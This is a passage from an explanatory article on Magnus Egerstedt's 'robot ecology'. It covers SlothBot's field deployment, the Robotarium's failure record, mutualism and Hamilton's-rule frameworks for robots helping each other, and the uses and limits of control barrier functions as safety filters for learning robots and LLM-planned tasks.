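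SlothBot was Egerstedt's own attempt at a long-lived robot. According to ASME's *Georgia Tech's SlothBot is Engineered to be Slow*, funding agencies needed persuading that a very slow robot was worthwhile, until he settled on environmental monitoring as its purpose. The team then had to decide where it should move. On the ground, branches, rocks and mud could trap it. Climbing was complicated, and a fall would end the mission. Drones used too much energy, and dirigibles were hard to maneuver. According to the article, the idea of moving along wires came from Pauli, who had seen sloths travel along the cargo wires of a cacao plantation.

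The first SlothBot, from 2019, had two bodies joined by a powered hinge, each with its own motor and wheel (World Economic Forum, *Meet the ‘Slothbot’, that's monitoring the environment very, very slowly*, 2019). The hinge let it hold one wire while it grabbed another. According to Notomista's slides, it weighed 1 kilogram, while two robots that inspect power lines weighed 60 and 100 kilograms.

A larger version, about three feet long, went up in the Atlanta Botanical Garden in May 2020. It hung some 50 feet above the ground on a single 100-foot cable, so it never had to switch wires. It measured temperature, weather, carbon dioxide and other things, and moved only when it had to, mainly to find sunlight to charge its batteries. Squirrels sat on it, and a hawk nesting nearby inspected it at first but then lost interest.

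The team had hoped SlothBot's deployment would last a few months, and it lasted 13. According to Georgia Tech (2021), Egerstedt called this "a resounding success" and said that the robot had lived for over a year "on its own". But the same account says that students visited for about an hour every week to lower the robot and check its motors and batteries. When it shut down in December and would not restart, a doctoral student, Carmen Jimenez, removed faulty capacitors and rebuilt its circuits.

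Without her, the mission would have ended after about seven months. That would still have met the original goal, and the deployment is good evidence that a small solar robot can cope with a year of Atlanta weather if someone maintains it. It is a weaker test of survival constraints, because there was only one robot on one cable and no conventionally controlled robot beside it. It is therefore unclear how much the controller contributed and how much came from the solar panels, the weatherproof shell and the students. The failure in December was in the electronics, and a barrier function for the battery does not protect against capacitor failures.

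Some remedies are mechanical. In *RaccoonBot*, Mendez-Flores, Pourshahidi and Egerstedt (2025) group SlothBot with robots that rely only on pulley friction to stay on the wire. Their successor robot drives its wheels through a worm gear, which the motor can turn but the wheels cannot, so the robot stays in place if the power fails. In tests, it held still on a 40-degree slope and stayed on a swinging rope. It also finds sunlight without a map by trying positions along the wire and keeping the one that gives the most power, and it searches again when the power drops by more than 20%.

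### The Robotarium's record

The Robotarium offers far more data than the garden. It officially opened in August 2017 with a 12-by-14-foot arena, room for over 100 small robots and wireless charging that lets it run around the clock, according to the project summary *CPS TTP Option Synergy Safe and Secure Open Access Multi Robot Systems*. When researchers went home because of the pandemic in March 2020, the laboratory kept running their experiments, Egerstedt said in a talk published by MathWorks (2020).

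Wilson, Glotfelter and colleagues (2021) report in *The Robotarium: Automation of a Remotely Accessible, Multi-Robot Testbed* that users submitted 3,402 remote experiments over one year. Of these, 0.76% failed in a way that required human intervention, or about 26 experiments, one every two weeks. The team credits methods for enforcing constraints, a new robot design and better software, so barrier functions alone don't explain the low rate.

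This is an excellent record for a shared laboratory. A robot in a forest must meet a higher standard, because one serious failure may end its deployment. If every experiment carried the same independent 0.76% risk, a robot would have about a 47% chance of completing 100 in a row without help. The Robotarium also has a flat floor, a roof and chargers in known places.

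## Reception, later work and use with learning robots, 2022 to 2026

The publisher promoted *Robot Ecology* with endorsements from three robotics researchers. Kristin Ytterstad Pettersen of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology praised its "novel and inspiring concept", Heiko Hamann of the University of Lübeck called it "a significant contribution", and Nikolaus Correll of the University of Colorado Boulder wrote that it rests on decades of Egerstedt's research. Publishers choose such quotations to sell books, so they are weak evidence of how the field received this one. A notice in Arab News' *What We Are Reading Today* (2021) repeated the publisher's description. Independent reviews in scholarly journals are hard to find, so citations are the best guide to the book's influence.

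Edmund Hunt, who studies robot swarms at the University of Bristol, took up the idea in two papers from September and October 2026. *Facultative Swarming* (Zhou and Hunt, 2026) proposes teams that follow a central planner while communication is good and switch to local rules when it fails. It cites the book in one sentence, as a precedent for letting the environment shape a robot's behavior. *Temperament Engineering* (Hunt, 2026) argues that designers should deliberately mix bold and cautious robots in a swarm. Hunt contrasts this with Egerstedt's approach, which he describes as fitting a single robot to its habitat. That description is slightly too narrow, since the 2018 article already applied survival constraints to a team.

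Barrier functions have spread much further than the ecological outlook itself, which seems to have only a small following outside Egerstedt's group. *Maintaining Strong r-Robustness in Reconfigurable Multi-Robot Networks using Control Barrier Functions* (2024), on keeping a robot team's communication network resilient, cites the 2018 article.

### Robots that help each other

Most of the later work comes from that group. In the earlier papers, robots mainly had to keep out of each other's way. At Irvine, Egerstedt and his students began to ask when robots should help each other. Ecologists call a relationship that benefits two species a mutualism, such as the one between figs and the wasps that pollinate them.

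*Collaboration in Multi-Robot Systems* (Karam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 framework by Nguyen, Jabbari and Egerstedt in which robots that move in different ways pair up and combine their barrier functions. Each robot's safe set can then grow to include places it could not enter alone.

A made-up case shows how this can work. A wheeled robot drives along the straight track, and at x = 10 the ground gives way to water that would ruin it. A floating robot can carry it if the distance s between them is at most half a meter. The wheeled robot is safe if it is on land or on the float, and the maximum expresses "or":

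h = max(10 − x, 0.5 − s)

| Position x | Distance to float s | h alone | h with the float |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 10.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| 14 | 0 | −4 | 0.5 |
| 14 | 1 | −4 | −0.5 |

The float makes the crossing possible, but in the last row it has drifted away and left the wheeled robot in the water. A robot that accepts help depends on its helper continuing to work. Karam and colleagues say the field's open questions include how to keep robots safe as they enter or leave such arrangements.

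Helping another robot also takes energy. *Mutualisms as a framework for multi-robot collaboration* (Nguyen, Rodriguez Curras and colleagues, 2025), a study that Egerstedt wrote with Pauli's group in Wisconsin, examined when the help is worth that energy. The study used a "rabbit" robot that moved faster and used less energy on land, and a "turtle" that did so in water. Colored squares on the workspace stood for the two terrains. The terrain changed often in some of the four landscapes and came in large blocks in others. Each robot had its own goals to reach, and the two either traveled alone or took turns carrying each other. "Carrying" meant driving close together, with the energy use of both robots counted as the leader's.

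That cost was mass times terrain resistance times distance, plus a fixed amount each time the robots joined, separated or changed places. Suppose each robot has a mass of 1 and faces a resistance of 1 on its favored terrain and 4 on the other. Over 10 meters of land and 10 of water, a robot alone uses 10 + 40 = 50 units. If the two cooperate, each moves a mass of 2 over its favored terrain and is carried over the other, using only 20 units. If each switch adds 2 units, cooperating uses less than traveling alone for up to 14 switches. At 15 the totals are equal, and beyond that the robots do better alone.

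The experiments showed the same pattern. On average, both robots completed tasks faster and kept more energy when they cooperated in landscapes where the terrain rarely changed, but not where it changed often. As the terrain became less varied, cooperation began to benefit the turtle before it benefited the rabbit.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that clumped resources may have helped mutualisms evolve in nature. Their experiment only weakly supports this, because a fixed penalty per switch already makes cooperation less attractive where there are more boundaries to cross. The experiment is more useful for finding the point at which cooperation becomes worthwhile for a particular pair of robots.

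Nguyen and colleagues also scored each robot's "fitness" as its longevity (the energy it had left) times the rate at which it completed tasks. The book makes survival a strict constraint, but under this score a robot can make up for a shorter life by working faster. They accept this trade-off and say that in some missions the task may matter more than how long the robot lasts.

### Hamilton's rule

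Butler and Egerstedt (2025), in *Hamilton's Rule for Enabling Altruism in Multi-Agent Systems*, asked whether robots should sometimes sacrifice themselves for their team, or at least volunteer for risky maneuvers. They started from the biologist William Hamilton's rule for when natural selection favors helping a relative:

rB ≥ C

Here B is the benefit to the relative, C is the cost to the helper and r is how closely they are related. In one of their examples, a lioness feeds her sister's starving cub. This saves one cub, at a cost to her equivalent to losing a quarter of one of her own. With r = 0.5, the weighted benefit of 0.5 exceeds the cost of 0.25, so helping is worthwhile.

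Robots have no genes, so Butler and Egerstedt measure losses and gains as progress on tasks, and replace relatedness with the importance of the neighbor's task divided by the importance of the robot's own. Unlike genetic relatedness, this ratio can exceed 1. Suppose a robot would lose 2 units of progress by yielding and its neighbor would gain 1. The robot should yield if the neighbor's task is three times as important as its own, because 3 × 1 is more than 2, but not if the tasks are equally important.

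They demonstrated the rule with two simulated robots that had to swap places head-on, which can end in deadlock. When their tasks were equally important, the robots found a way around each other. When one task mattered less, the robot doing it backed up and took the longer detour. The robots tended to move apart but had no strict collision constraint, so the example shows how they yield but does not guarantee their safety.

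In *Resource Allocation with Multi-Team Collaboration Based on Hamilton's Rule* (2025), Karam, Lin and colleagues applied the same rule to whole teams. One team gives a robot to another if the receiver's gain, weighted by the importance of its mission, exceeds the giver's loss. They assumed that each extra robot helps a team, but by no more than the one before.

Suppose a team scores 10, 16, 20, 22 or 23 points with one, two, three, four or five robots. Team A has four robots and team B has two. If their missions are equally important, A gives B one robot, losing 2 points while B gains 4. The trading then stops, because with another transfer A would lose 4 points and B would gain only 2. If B's mission is three times as important, B's 2-point gain counts as 6, which is more than A's loss of 4, so A gives up a second robot.

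Karam and colleagues present a proof that such trades always end at the best overall division. The result requires at least that every team can trade directly with every other. Suppose team A would lose 1 point by giving up a robot, B would gain 1 from an extra robot but lose 5 by giving one up, and C would gain 3 from an extra robot. If A and C can trade only through B, no single trade satisfies the rule, although passing a robot from A to C through B would add 2 points overall.

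Both papers take the importance of each task as given. This brings back the tuning problem that Egerstedt raised against weighted costs, because if the designer overrates one team's mission, that team will draw robots away from the others. But the rule allows sacrifices that a strict constraint would forbid. In *Inspirations from Nature* (2025), from UCI Samueli School of Engineering, doctoral student Diana Morales describes a robot that risks running out of battery to gather information for another while they map an area together.

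### New robots and a prediction

The group has also kept building robots for outdoor monitoring. The RaccoonBot, SlothBot's successor, hangs on a wire near the entrance to Crystal Cove State Park in California and measures the microclimate. According to the UCI Samueli School of Engineering, an OtterBot will come next, at Dana Point, and will travel up and down a wire beneath a buoy to measure ocean conditions.

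In *Magnus Egerstedt talks about his priorities*, a UNC-Chapel Hill interview from around the time he became provost in March 2026, Egerstedt predicted that robot ecology would become "its own scientific field in 10 years or so". Many more groups would have to take it up for that to happen.

In the same interview he discussed artificial intelligence in teaching and research. He wants students in every discipline to graduate fluent in AI, with solid foundations, problem-solving skills and creativity. He also wants the university to have a comprehensive AI strategy. He took no position on whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe.

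### Letting a robot learn

His group's work is relevant to AI in a more practical way. A learning robot improves by trying actions, some of which could wreck it. A barrier filter can sit between the learned controller and the motors and correct only the unsafe commands. The nominal input can come from a neural network or a handwritten formula, because the proof of safety does not depend on the source of a command.

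The engineer still has to be careful about what the robot learns from the corrections. If the learning program records the speed it commanded instead of the corrected speed, it will learn from incorrect data. If it is not penalized for corrections, it may never learn to slow down by itself, which becomes dangerous if someone later removes the filter.

The filter also needs an accurate model of how the robot responds to commands, or at least a limit on how wrong the model can be. In *Data-Driven Robust Barrier Functions for Safe, Long-Term Operation*, a 2021 paper from Egerstedt's group, Emam, Glotfelter and colleagues let the robots learn that limit. Their method surrounds the possible errors with a shape with a finite number of corners. If a command is safe for the error at every corner, it is safe for every error inside the shape.

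Suppose the wheels of the robot on the straight track deliver between 80% and 110% of the commanded speed. When the robot drives toward the wall, the worst case is 110%, so the commanded speed limit one meter away drops from 1 to 1/1.1, or about 0.91. If something pushes the robot half a meter past the line, the worst case is 80%, so the command to back up must be 0.625 instead of 0.5. The quadratic program includes both extremes as linear constraints and can still run in real time.

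Emam and colleagues estimated the errors with Gaussian processes, a statistical method that gives both a prediction and a measure of its uncertainty. The robots drove to the places where the predictions were most uncertain, and the computer updated the model after every 50 measurements. Before the first update, the computer assumed large errors. In one quarter of the Robotarium's arena, the researchers cut the robots' inputs to 80% to imitate difficult ground. The robots learned this difference without colliding.

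A second test measured how much this caution slowed the robots. Seven robots repeatedly crossed to the opposite side of a circle for 30 minutes. With the ordinary filter, they completed 82 crossings but began violating the collision constraint after five. With the robust filter, they never violated it but completed only 42 crossings, partly because three crossings took unusually long, probably due to network delays.

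These robots learned about their own errors while a handwritten controller chose where they went, so the tests provide little evidence of how a learned controller would behave with the filter. The guarantee was also only probabilistic, because the error limits covered about 95% of cases. The method assumed that the errors did not change over time, although Emam and colleagues give motor wear as one reason long-lived robots need it. A robot in the field for a year would therefore have to keep relearning its error limits.

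A more recent system, which Karam and colleagues describe in their 2026 survey, assigns robots to teams in a firefighting task. Some robots detect fires and others carry water. A neural network proposes transfers between teams, and separate checks block any transfer that would leave a team without the sensing it needs.

### What else the guarantee needs

Even with a perfect model of its wheels, a robot can misjudge its position or remaining charge. Garg, Usevitch and colleagues (2023), in *Advances in the Theory of Control Barrier Functions*, handle this by shrinking the safe set. If the engineer knows the largest possible measurement error, the robot can keep h larger than any change that error could cause in h.

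Suppose the invented robot with h = E − 10 − 2d has a charge reading that may be off by up to 5 percentage points and a distance reading that may be off by up to 1 meter. Then h may be off by up to 5 + 2 = 7. When the robot is 10 meters from its charger, it must start for home at a reading of 37% instead of 30%, so it loses 7 seconds of work on each trip. A margin like this doesn't work if a sensor breaks and its error has no known limit.

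The motors and brakes must also be strong enough to carry out the correction. Beaver (2024), in *Optimal Control Barrier Functions*, studies barriers that require more than a machine can deliver. For example, when the car on the wet road is traveling at 20 meters per second and is 30 meters from the wall, the simple cascade from the persistification work places it inside the safe set but requires it to brake at 10 meters per second squared, when its brakes can manage only 6.

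Beaver derives the barrier that leaves a machine as much freedom as its limits allow. For the car, this gives the same speed limit as the earlier function based on braking distance, about 19 meters per second here. A car at this limit has to brake as hard as it can, which leaves no margin for a patch of ice. The derivation covers only one safety constraint at a time.

Beaver lists several remedies that other researchers have proposed for conflicts between constraints, such as the blocked way to the charger. Engineers can check for conflicts before deployment, but only in the situations they have thought to model. They can add constraints that keep the robot away from conflicts, but these also restrict what it can do. They can also soften the less critical constraints or switch some off, but then the robot loses the protection those constraints gave.

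The hardest requirement is that the safe set describe the real danger. Hunt suggests using barrier functions in nuclear inspection, with a tight radiation limit for cautious robots and a looser one for bold scouts, but he has not tested this. The designer would set these limits, and scouts that stayed inside their safe set could still fail if the designer had overestimated how much radiation their electronics can take.

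Field trials can reveal dangers that the designer missed, as SlothBot's did with its capacitors. But a robot may have to fail before anyone learns which constraint to add, and some failures can't be prevented by any control input. Each new constraint also makes conflicts among the constraints more likely.

Describing the danger becomes harder as robots take on more varied work. Karam and colleagues describe systems in which large language models divide a human instruction into subtasks and assign them to a robot arm, a walking robot and a drone. Hunt proposes that low-level limits could override unsafe plans from such models. A barrier function could keep the drone from hitting the arm, but constraints on position, speed or charge will not stop the arm from throwing away the wrong object if the model converts the instruction into the wrong subtask. Karam and colleagues say that deciding when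 a robot team can carry out a proposed plan, and when the plan should go back to a person, is an open problem.
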